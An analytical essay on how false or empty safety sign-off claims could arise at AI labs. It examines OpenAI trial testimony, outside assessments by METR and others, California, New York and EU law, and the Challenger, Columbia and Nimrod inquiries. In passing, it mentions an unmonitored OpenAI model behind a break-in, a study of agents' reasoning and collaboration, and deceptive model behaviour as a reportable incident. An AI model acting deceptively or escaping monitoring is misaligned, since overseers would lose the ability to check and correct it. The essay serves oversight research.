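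Witnesses under oath have a reason not to lie, but they can still misremember. The jury heard testimony in 2026 about events from 2022 and 2023. Zilis recalled messages that she had not remembered in her deposition, and explained that she had since gone through the documents many times. She said that she could see another exchange on the page but that it was "not in my neurons". Records made at the time can help, but they don't always make things clearer. According to The Verge's article on Murati's deposition, her records mostly confused her own story of Altman's removal.

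The witnesses also weren't independent. According to the DeepLearning.AI summary of Hagey's account, Murati, Toner and Sutskever had begun documenting Altman's behaviour before the firing, and Murati had shared her doubts with board members. McCauley testified that Sutskever had emailed her about a document with dozens of pages of examples. If McCauley learned of the supposed legal exemption from Murati or Sutskever, her testimony adds little to Murati's, just as three colleagues who all heard "approved" from the same manager count as one witness. A sworn account from Kwon would be worth more than another director's recollection, because he could say at first hand what the legal department had decided.

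Most people know the testimony only through reporters, who sometimes make mistakes. The Mendocino Voice quotes Altman as answering "I think so" to Molo's opening question, while Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) has "I believe so", a harmless difference. But the same Bloomberg article says that Murati recalled *Musk* "creating chaos" among top executives, while Reuters reported that she said this about Altman. Reuters is probably right, since the rest of her criticism was about Altman. If a professional reporter covering the trial could apparently attribute a serious accusation to the wrong man, busy executives could plausibly garble an approval.

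All three episodes happened at one company, OpenAI, in its first years of selling a very popular product, and it has since changed how it reviews models. They can't show how common false sign-off claims are at AI labs, or even how common they were at OpenAI. Toner found out about the GPT-4 enhancements because she asked for the papers, and Murati found out about the exemption because she went to Kwon. If other executives made false claims that nobody checked, the people who heard them would have had nothing to testify about. But hostile lawyers with years to prepare also had a strong incentive to present the worst examples they could find, so these three may be far from typical of how OpenAI's managers reported approvals.

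## What outside assessors and the law can check

Helen Toner could test Altman's claim about the GPT-4 enhancements because, as a director, she could ask for the papers. Mira Murati could test his claim about the legal department because she knew the man who ran it. People outside a lab usually have neither advantage, but several outside organisations now assess AI labs and several governments regulate them. Some of these checks might expose a false sign-off claim.

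Suppose an executive falsely tells a colleague in a corridor that the safety group has waived its review of a new model. He writes nothing down, she believes him, and her team releases the model. Outsiders could find out by hearing about the conversation or by noticing that nobody reviewed the model.

### Grading the published rules

Anyone can read a lab's safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies for the research group SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria based on practices from older dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they published supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

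The marks were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low marks may be natural for a young industry held to the standards of much older ones. But a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could do much better by adopting practices that other companies already use.

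The criteria for governance include whether a company names an owner for each major risk and whether it has rules for deciding if a release goes ahead. Both would help the colleague in the corridor. If she knows who owns the risk, she can ask that person about the waiver. She also knows that a spoken waiver doesn't count if the rules allow only written ones.

Governance is also where companies had the most room to improve. The median score was 20%, but a company that copied the best practices of the others would have scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be partly because labs can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet. They found that frameworks often left unclear who made the final decision or could veto a release. Most frameworks also used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for serious steps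 such as pausing development. Under rules like these, an executive has little need to invent a waiver, because they can skip a review by saying it wasn't appropriate.

Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. An audit team could catch the false waiver without hearing about the conversation, just by comparing the list of released models with the list of reviews and asking about any model that appeared on only one.

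Stelling and colleagues point out that high marks wouldn't prove that a lab follows its rules, because they graded documents and not conduct. An executive could falsely claim safety sign-off even at the company with the best framework. The scores also date from December 2025, and since then Anthropic and Google DeepMind have issued new versions of their frameworks and OpenAI has been rewriting its own. A framework score is most useful as a measure of how easily people inside the company could catch a false claim.

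### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has seen some of what Anthropic doesn't publish, on terms that have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the internal version of the company's August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a veto right weakens even a published review, because readers can't tell whether the company would have allowed a harsher one.

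METR had much better access for a second project, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers between 12 August and 29 October, but could refuse individual requests. METR didn't use the unreleased models itself, and hadn't asked to.

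METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A claim that a model is below a threshold can work much like an exemption claim, because it may determine whether extra precautions apply.

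METR also thought that the public report understated the speed-up. Anthropic publicly described the gain from AI as significant but less than twofold, while in the private version it gave a central estimate of just under two and said a factor above two seemed plausible. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

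This statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. Anthropic had also written in the private version that its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which is a fair reason for choosing the cautious wording. But the public version left out how close the estimate was to 2.

METR could see the difference because Anthropic had put both versions in writing. An assessor who asked for the safety group's decision on each released model would expose the false waiver through a similar comparison. But the project was about the pace of research, so it would have revealed a false claim about an approval only by luck.

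The public can't repeat METR's check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

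Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of the assessment. METR is more credible than a launch manager because it has less to gain from a favourable verdict, but it noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone can clearly confirm or refute. She is probably right about claims such as "this model won't try to escape human control". A sign-off is much easier to check, because an assessor needs no new science to find out whether the safety group waived the review. Outside assessors have understandably concentrated on the hard questions about models, but they could also check sign-offs with little extra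 work.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a Redwood researcher under contract to METR spent six days on the premises, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026.

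OpenAI had planned only the first visit. It invited the investigators back twice, first to clear up questions about the data and run more experiments, and then to give them fuller records after they had noted gaps. A company that wanted only a quick endorsement would probably not have invited them back.

However, the investigation was narrow in both period and subject. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything the investigators examined dated from 7 July or later, and Fortune (2026) described the assignment as covering only 7 to 13 July. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and how good the company's own investigation and planned repairs were. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before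 publication, and their job didn't include confirming its claims.

The investigators published 91 pages, but these limits kept them from examining the question most closely related to a sign-off. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model behind the break-in. It would be useful to know whether someone decided that the model could run unmonitored or nobody considered the matter, and whether anyone believed that a safety team had agreed.

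OpenAI agreed in advance that METR's investigators could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could redact anything else that was non-public. The two sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers where OpenAI had redacted something, and METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions except where noted. For example, OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases.

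METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments. Its need for good relations with companies probably matters more. METR was unusually frank in acknowledging this need, and said it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction, although METR stood by its substantive conclusions. An assessor who hopes to be invited back has some of the same reasons for tact as an engineer who has to keep working with her manager.

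### Employee-like access, as promised and as delivered

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let outsiders see more. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators*, dated 15 October 2026, that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Altman had promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September, a date given in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

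On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced "embedded assessors" from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They mostly assess model behaviour and the systems that monitor models.

The assessors have been open about how the terms of their access differ from what was promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the organisation's access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks from early December with a handful of models, selected internal tests and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. They can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, with six people inside the company for four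 months.

The terms on talking to staff are the important ones for detecting a false waiver. Apollo's assessors may speak to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, as reported in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who suspects that an executive invented a waiver is unlikely to come forward under those terms.

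Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Slack could matter even for a claim made in person, because somebody would probably type "safety waived this one" before the launch to explain the missing report. An assessor who could search for "waived" might find that message in minutes.

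OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to meet employees who aren't on the list and have a way to obtain official statements about things they learn informally. These are reasonable points about a pilot, but the programme still isn't what Altman promised. Mowshowitz is glad it exists and thinks the assessors are good choices, but he also concludes that it falls short of the pledge. He finds it plausible that the programme satisfies OpenAI's separate commitment, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with outside evaluators.

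The procedure for official statements could help check sign-offs. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employee discussions unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how that limits its conclusions. If an engineer tells Apollo that the safety group waived a review, for example, Apollo could ask OpenAI to attest to the waiver. Either answer would be informative, because a company with a real waiver on file has little reason to refuse. But if the person drafting the attestation simply asks the executive, the result is just another secondhand report of approval.

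Transluce will also give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take concerns directly to the committee if lower levels don't resolve them. An executive who misstated an approval would have trouble blocking those reports. But Transluce's assignment concerns tests of how models behave, so it would find the missing review only by chance.

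### What California's law reaches

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. Most of its duties have been in force since January 2026. The heaviest apply to large frontier developers, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the models needing the most computing power.

SB 53 comes closest to covering the executive's remark. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bars a large frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about how it is implementing or complying with its own framework. "The safety group waived the review" sounds like such a statement, and the wording doesn't limit the ban to public statements.

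But the ban applies to statements by the developer. An executive who misleads a colleague is deceiving the company's own staff, so he may not be speaking for the company. Most of the section containing the ban also concerns documents that a developer publishes or sends to the state. A court could rule either way, and a prosecutor would rather not rely on an informal conversation that two people remember differently.

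The ban also exempts a statement made in good faith if it was reasonable under the circumstances. This might protect an honest executive who misunderstood the safety group, but one who never asked the group would have trouble calling his belief reasonable. The exemption could also help the company if its staff repeat his claim in a public document without knowing that it is false. Their case would be weaker if the lab kept good records and they could have quickly looked up the waiver but didn't.

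SB 53 applies more easily to the model's release than to the executive's false claim of sign-off. A large frontier developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If the framework required a review and nobody waived it, the company broke its own rules by releasing the model without one, whatever the executive said or believed. The attorney general could make that case from release dates and review records. Vague frameworks make this harder. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as violating a framework is legally unclear, and a company that promised reviews only "as appropriate" has a defence.

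The law may also require the company to put the claim in writing. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it has to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. If an assessment never took place, the colleague's team would have to either invent one, which would make the company's public statement false, or leave it out, which anyone reading the summary could notice.

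The executive can avoid this too, by claiming that the model is only a minor modification. Each company describes in its own framework how it decides whether a change is big enough to require disclosure. One false exemption claim could remove both the internal review and the public document that might have revealed that the review was missing. For a model that only the company's staff use, outsiders would see even less. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the developer sends summaries of the risks from such models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the summaries stay confidential.

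### Who could report it

The colleague can't report a lie she believes, but someone in the safety group is more likely to notice it when customers start using a model the group never discussed. SB 53 protects that person because its whistleblower rules cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the launch team might not qualify. Legislators removed contractors from the protection late in the process, according to the Assembly's analysis.

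A protected employee may go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain other colleagues. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The employee doesn't have to be certain, which is important here because the safety group's member knows only that there was no review, and may not know why.

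Large developers must also run an internal reporting channel. Someone who uses it is entitled to monthly updates on the investigation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), and the company must give risk staff a yearly notice of their rights. The updates make it harder for a company to quietly drop a complaint. The channel would be the best legal way to learn the truth about the waiver if the executive didn't control the investigation.

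The penalties are small for companies of this size. Only the attorney general can enforce these provisions, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to another law firm, McGuireWoods (2025). Legislators had earlier proposed $10 million. If a company gained $10 million by launching a week early, it would still be $9 million ahead after being caught and fined the full $1 million. The fine also falls on the company, not the executive, who may lose nothing personally unless the board acts. Bad publicity would probably do more to deter both.

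SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* lists death and injury as incidents, but also deceptive model behaviour that makes a catastrophe more likely, even if no harm has occurred. Skipping a review is not in itself an incident, so these reports would reveal the waiver only if the model later caused one.

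### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general could sue over missing reports or false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 it doesn't yet cover the executive's remark.

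Once it does, it will raise the same doubt about whether an internal remark counts as a statement by the company. The more promising part may be the new office it creates within the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Permanent staff could develop a routine, and comparing a list of released models with a list of completed reviews would be a good start.

The European Union relies more on documents that companies send to officials. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the accompanying Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their frameworks and a report on each covered model explaining why they think its risks are acceptable. They must also define who in the company is responsible for managing these risks.

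None of this directly forbids an executive to mislead a colleague in conversation, but the Code would cover the consequences. If the company told the AI Office that a review had taken place, or that the model didn't need one, it would be repeating his claim to a regulator who can ask for the evidence. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider for supplying incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request.

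Under the Act, the maximum fine for these providers is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and regulators can impose it from 2 August 2026. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, that could mean $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The imaginary company that gained $10 million by launching early would lose money on average if the chance of a full fine exceeded about 1.7% (10/600). Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the real threshold would be higher. Even so, an EU fine is large enough that a company's lawyers would want to see the waiver before describing it to EU regulators.

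No regulator appears to have penalised an AI lab under any of these laws for a false claim about a safety review. This is weak evidence about how common such claims are, because most of California's law has been in force for less than a year and the Commission has been able to impose fines for only four months. The public also has few ways to spot any case regulators missed, since California won't begin publishing even anonymised summaries of reported incidents until 2027.

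### The memorandum on OpenAI's releases

Fines come after a release, but a separate agreement lets a committee at OpenAI prevent one. In October 2025, as OpenAI was restructuring its for-profit business, it signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The memorandum allows the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board to require safety measures for a model, including halting its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

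This makes the executive's claim less powerful at OpenAI than elsewhere. Even a genuine waiver from the internal Safety Advisory Group wouldn't bind the committee, so he can't remove a model from the committee's authority by saying that the group has agreed.

But the committee has to know there is something to stop. If its members, like OpenAI's directors in 2022, learn about releases mainly from the company's executives, they depend on the people whose claims they may need to doubt. Transluce's right to approach members directly helps a little, because it gives them one source the executives don't control. Members could get a better one by asking the Safety Advisory Group for its own written decision before each release.

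## Accident inquiries: Challenger, Columbia and Nimrod

If OpenAI's committee received every Safety Advisory Group decision in writing, an executive would find it hard to invent an approval, but even a genuine written approval can be little evidence of safety. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 with a full set of signed certificates, and the Royal Air Force was flying a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft in 2006 with a signed safety case. Everyone aboard died in both accidents. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, after engineers had asked for photographs of possible damage and hadn't received them.

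Official inquiries into all three accidents questioned the people involved and read their internal papers, so the public knows more about these failed reviews than about any at an AI lab. None of the three involved a plain forgery, in which someone reports an approval that nobody gave.

### The certificates for Challenger

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, with seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets, which the contractor Morton Thiokol had built. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint, but they stiffened in the cold. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared a cold ring to a brick being shoved into a crack, and a warm one to a sponge.

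President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes four levels of approval. Contractors, at the lowest level, certified in writing that their parts were ready to fly. Project managers at NASA's centres then reviewed the parts they were responsible for. Lawrence Mulloy, at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, was the project manager for the boosters. The next level was Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme from Houston, and the top level was Jesse Moore, head of space flight at NASA headquarters. Moore chaired the main review about two weeks before each launch, and a management team met the day before launch to deal with anything new.

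NASA followed this procedure for Challenger. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, signed the company's certificate on 9 January. He and Mulloy signed an endorsement of it on 15 January. Neither document mentioned any problem with the O-rings, and the commission found no mention of one in the rest of the review, which filled several inches of paper.

Yet since December 1982 NASA had classed the O-rings as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after engineers found that a main seal had failed on an earlier flight, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone resolves the problem or waives the constraint. Mulloy waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

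These were real exemptions, because Mulloy had the power to grant them. But he both imposed the constraint and waived it, and he didn't have to show anyone above him what he had done. The commission criticised NASA for having no system that forced every level of management to consider waivers. Moore couldn't tell a booster with a waived constraint from one with no problems.

Mulloy told the commission that everyone had known about the O-rings and that the review records would prove it. The commission checked and found he was wrong. Aldrich made his own search and found that one earlier review had discussed the damage in some detail, a review in early 1985 had referred back to that discussion, and later reviews had noted only that the damage had happened again and was not a concern. He also found that the booster project had not been classing O-ring damage as an anomaly. Every anomaly went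 into a log and his office had to close each one formally, but the project no longer had to report the damage once it treated it as normal.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January, NASA postponed the launch by a day because of wind and asked everyone whether they saw any obstacle to flying the next morning. Nobody mentioned the boosters. That afternoon, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature at launch might be about 26°F (−3°C). On previous flights, the O-rings had never been colder than 53°F (12°C).

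They raised this with NASA by telephone at 5:45 pm. Two Marshall managers interpreted the call differently. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol wanted a delay, and he advised his boss, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich. Reinartz thought Thiokol was only raising questions. He later confirmed to the commission that it was his decision not to tell Aldrich.

A second call began at 8:45 pm. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Mulloy asked Kilminster for his view, and Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch either. At this point the safety gate was working as NASA had designed it, because the contractor was refusing to sign.

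NASA's managers objected. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch and that NASA might have to wait until April to satisfy it. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. The most senior manager in the room, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Then Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other vice-president made the decision without the engineers.

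At about 11 pm Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy wanted the recommendation in writing, so Kilminster signed a page and faxed it.

The engineers' case had gaps. The worst leak of soot past a seal had come on the coldest flight, but some soot had also got through on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly had seen the parts from both flights and was sure the leak on the cold flight was much worse, but he couldn't put numbers on his concern when NASA asked him to.

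Thiokol's engineers shouldn't have needed to prove that the launch was unsafe. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that on this night it was trying to prove that it wasn't. He said he didn't notice the reversal until days later. The same evidence can lead to opposite decisions depending on who has to prove what. Suppose the engineers' data justified a 20% estimate that the seal would fail. The shuttle would stay on the ground if NASA launched only when the risk was demonstrably below 1%, but it would fly if NASA launched unless someone showed that failure was more likely than not.

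### What the people in charge heard

Mulloy and Reinartz spoke to Aldrich by phone at about 11:30 that night. They told him that the ships sent to recover the used boosters were struggling in high seas and that NASA might lose some parachutes, but they didn't mention the argument about the O-rings. Aldrich decided to go ahead with the launch.

At 5 am the two men told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold but that the matter was settled. Lucas learned that Thiokol had first recommended against flying below 53°F. He told the commission that he didn't pass this on because he then saw the page Kilminster had signed. He also said that Reinartz had described Thiokol and Marshall as unanimous. In fact, Boisjoly and Thompson had opposed the launch to the end.

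When Rogers asked Moore, Aldrich, Thomas and the director of the Kennedy Space Center whether they had known of Thiokol's objections before the launch, all four said no. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known.

Confirming the approval with Thiokol wouldn't have helped them. If Aldrich had phoned Kilminster at midnight to ask whether Thiokol recommended launching, Kilminster would have truthfully said yes. Aldrich would have had to ask whether anyone had objected, or what Thiokol had recommended at nine o'clock. The signed page gave only the final answer, which made people less likely to ask these questions, as it did with Lucas.

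Challenger is therefore mainly a case of reviewers approving the launch on misleading evidence. Moore and Aldrich did their part of the review, but the papers and conversations they relied on left out the main danger. Thiokol's managers had spent hours on the evidence before overruling their engineers, so their final recommendation wasn't an empty sign-off.

### Did the managers know what they were doing?

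The commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission thought that managers at both organisations knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan took a different view in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the accident and discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that the managers had broken hardly any rules. Even waiving a launch constraint was an official procedure. She thought the problem was the normalization of deviance, the process by which a group comes to accept repeated departures from its own standards.

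The O-rings are a clear example of this process. The designers hadn't meant hot gas to damage the rings. When it did, engineers studied the damage, found that the ring had still sealed, and concluded that it had some margin. After that, they treated the same amount of damage as within their experience, and slightly worse damage as only slightly outside it. By the night of the teleconference, Thiokol's managers took reassurance from a calculation that the main ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far. They were measuring the margin from earlier damage, although the original standard was no erosion.

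Some of the commission's own evidence supports Vaughan. Mulloy argued that he had no duty to tell Aldrich about the O-rings, since the cold broke no launch rule and needed no waiver. He did discuss the rough seas, as the launch rules required, because they exceeded a limit. He seems to have been following the rules. Aldrich replied that the rules required managers to report critical problems to him. But Mulloy had come to believe that the O-ring problem wasn't critical, which is the kind of belief Vaughan describes.

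It could also be that Mulloy and Reinartz told Aldrich about the parachutes because that news was unlikely to stop the launch, and kept quiet about the seals because that news might have stopped it. The testimony doesn't rule this out. Reinartz had ignored Lovingood's direct advice to involve Aldrich, and the managers at Thiokol knew that their engineers were against launching.

The managers knowingly overruled the engineers, and Boisjoly, who disagreed with them, accepted that managers have the right to do that. But nobody has shown that the managers expected the seal to fail. Drift explains the six waivers better than deceit does, because a manager who thought each flight might kill the crew would probably not have signed six times. Drift explains the last night less well. By then the engineers had said plainly that this launch was different, and the managers needed a reason to disregard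 them. Deadlines and a valuable contract gave them a motive to find one, whether or not they were aware of it.

The disagreement matters less to review design than it seems, because a rule that sent every contractor's objection to Moore would have worked whether managers were sincere or cynical, provided they obeyed it.

### Columbia's missing photographs

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam fell from Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle reached orbit and the crew carried out their mission. On 1 February, as they returned to Earth, hot gas entered the wing through the damage and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven.

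NASA's photographic analysts confirmed the strike the day after launch and emailed a report and video clips around NASA and its contractors. Over the following days, engineers and managers asked three times for pictures of the shuttle in orbit but never got any. The investigators also counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to the part of their report reproduced by Spaceflight Now.

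The engineers had the same problem as Lund. They wanted pictures to work out how bad the damage was, but managers wanted them to show a definite need for the pictures first. The best way to show that need was to establish that the damage was serious, which required the pictures. The investigators observed that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when NASA's normal rule was that someone had to prove it was safe.

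Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights and they had all come home, so managers tended to see foam strikes as damage to repair after landing. The normalization of deviance fits Columbia at least as well as Challenger. Columbia had no equivalent of the Challenger O-ring engineers' formal recommendation, which managers reversed.

Columbia also shows two of the ways a sign-off can fail. An analysis that lacked the most useful evidence misled managers into concluding that the foam was no danger to the flight. A look at the wing might have corrected them, but it never took place. An AI lab would make the same mistake if it decided not to run a test because nobody had yet proved the model dangerous.

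### What NASA changed, and whether it lasted

The Rogers Commission criticised what it called a "silent safety" programme, in which budget cuts had left safety staff short of people, independence and authority. Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a safety culture struggling to maintain what was left of a once robust system, although it had expected a vigorous safety organisation that bore little resemblance to the old one. It also found that managers and engineers were overconfident and often bureaucratic.

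According to Spaceflight Now's summary, the board wanted NASA to set up an independent technical authority with complete control over the shuttle's technical requirements and any waivers of them. It also wanted an independent safety organisation with authority over safety staff at every level. The managers responsible for launching on time would no longer decide which requirements to waive. If Challenger's boosters had come under such an authority, Mulloy would have had to ask someone outside his project for each of the six waivers. That person might have granted the first waiver but would have had less reason than Mulloy to keep granting them.

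NASA created a technical authority and later reorganised it, giving the job to engineering, safety and medical officials who report outside the programmes they check. According to BTW Media, an independent group judged that NASA had met the intent of only 12 of the 15 recommendations that the board wanted carried out before the shuttles flew again. NASA launched anyway in July 2005. A large piece of foam came off another part of the tank, and NASA grounded the shuttles again while engineers changed the design.

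The shuttles flew 22 more times after Columbia, until 2011, without losing another crew. This is only weak evidence that the risk had fallen. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about 68%.

The more recent case of Boeing's Starliner capsule suggests that some of the old problems returned or had persisted. In June 2024, Starliner carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on a test flight planned to last eight to fourteen days. Its propulsion system malfunctioned on the way. NASA sent the capsule home without them that September and brought them back later on a different spacecraft.

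An investigation team finished its report on Starliner's crewed test flight in November 2025, according to Space and Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*. NASA released the report in February 2026 and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category and the same one as Challenger and Columbia, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership and could, if uncorrected, lead to a culture "incompatible with human spaceflight", Scientific American reported. Boeing said the report would reinforce its existing work to improve the capsule, according to NASASpaceflight (2026).

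Isaacman's criticism is too general to show that anyone signed a false or empty certificate before the Starliner launch, or that the technical authority failed. But NASA took about twenty months after the flight to rank it with its worst accidents, and until then it didn't formally count as one. The booster project had kept O-ring damage out of the log in much the same way, by not calling it an anomaly.

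On the other hand, NASA's most important decision about Starliner went the way Boisjoly would have wanted. Boeing maintained that the capsule could bring the astronauts home safely. NASA's managers weren't convinced, and they brought it back empty without asking anyone to prove that it would fail. It landed without trouble, so they may have been overcautious, but they were right to put the burden of proof back on those who said the capsule was safe.

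### Nimrod: a safety case that nobody had read

Of these cases, Nimrod is the closest to a false sign-off. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan within minutes of refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and his findings appeared as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

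From 2002, British regulations required a safety case for every military aircraft, an idea AI labs have since borrowed. BAE Systems, which had taken over the Nimrod's original manufacturers, did the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds.

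BAE was supposed to identify each hazard, assess it and show how to control it. According to *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, it left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning that nobody had dealt with them, and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot pipe, was both open and unclassified.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the work properly. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had deliberately not disclosed how many hazards were still open. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he said the supposedly completed safety case was handed over and signed off in a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

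The project team signed without reading BAE's reports carefully. It had given the task to a fairly junior person with too little supervision. QinetiQ's representative at the crucial meeting was poorly briefed, asked no intelligent questions, and later signed without having read any of the reports. Afterwards the project team dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable".

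The project team and QinetiQ gave empty sign-offs. BAE gave misleading evidence by leading its customer to believe that a required check was complete when it wasn't. This comes close to a false sign-off claim, but BAE misdescribed its own work rather than claiming an approval that someone else had refused or never considered.

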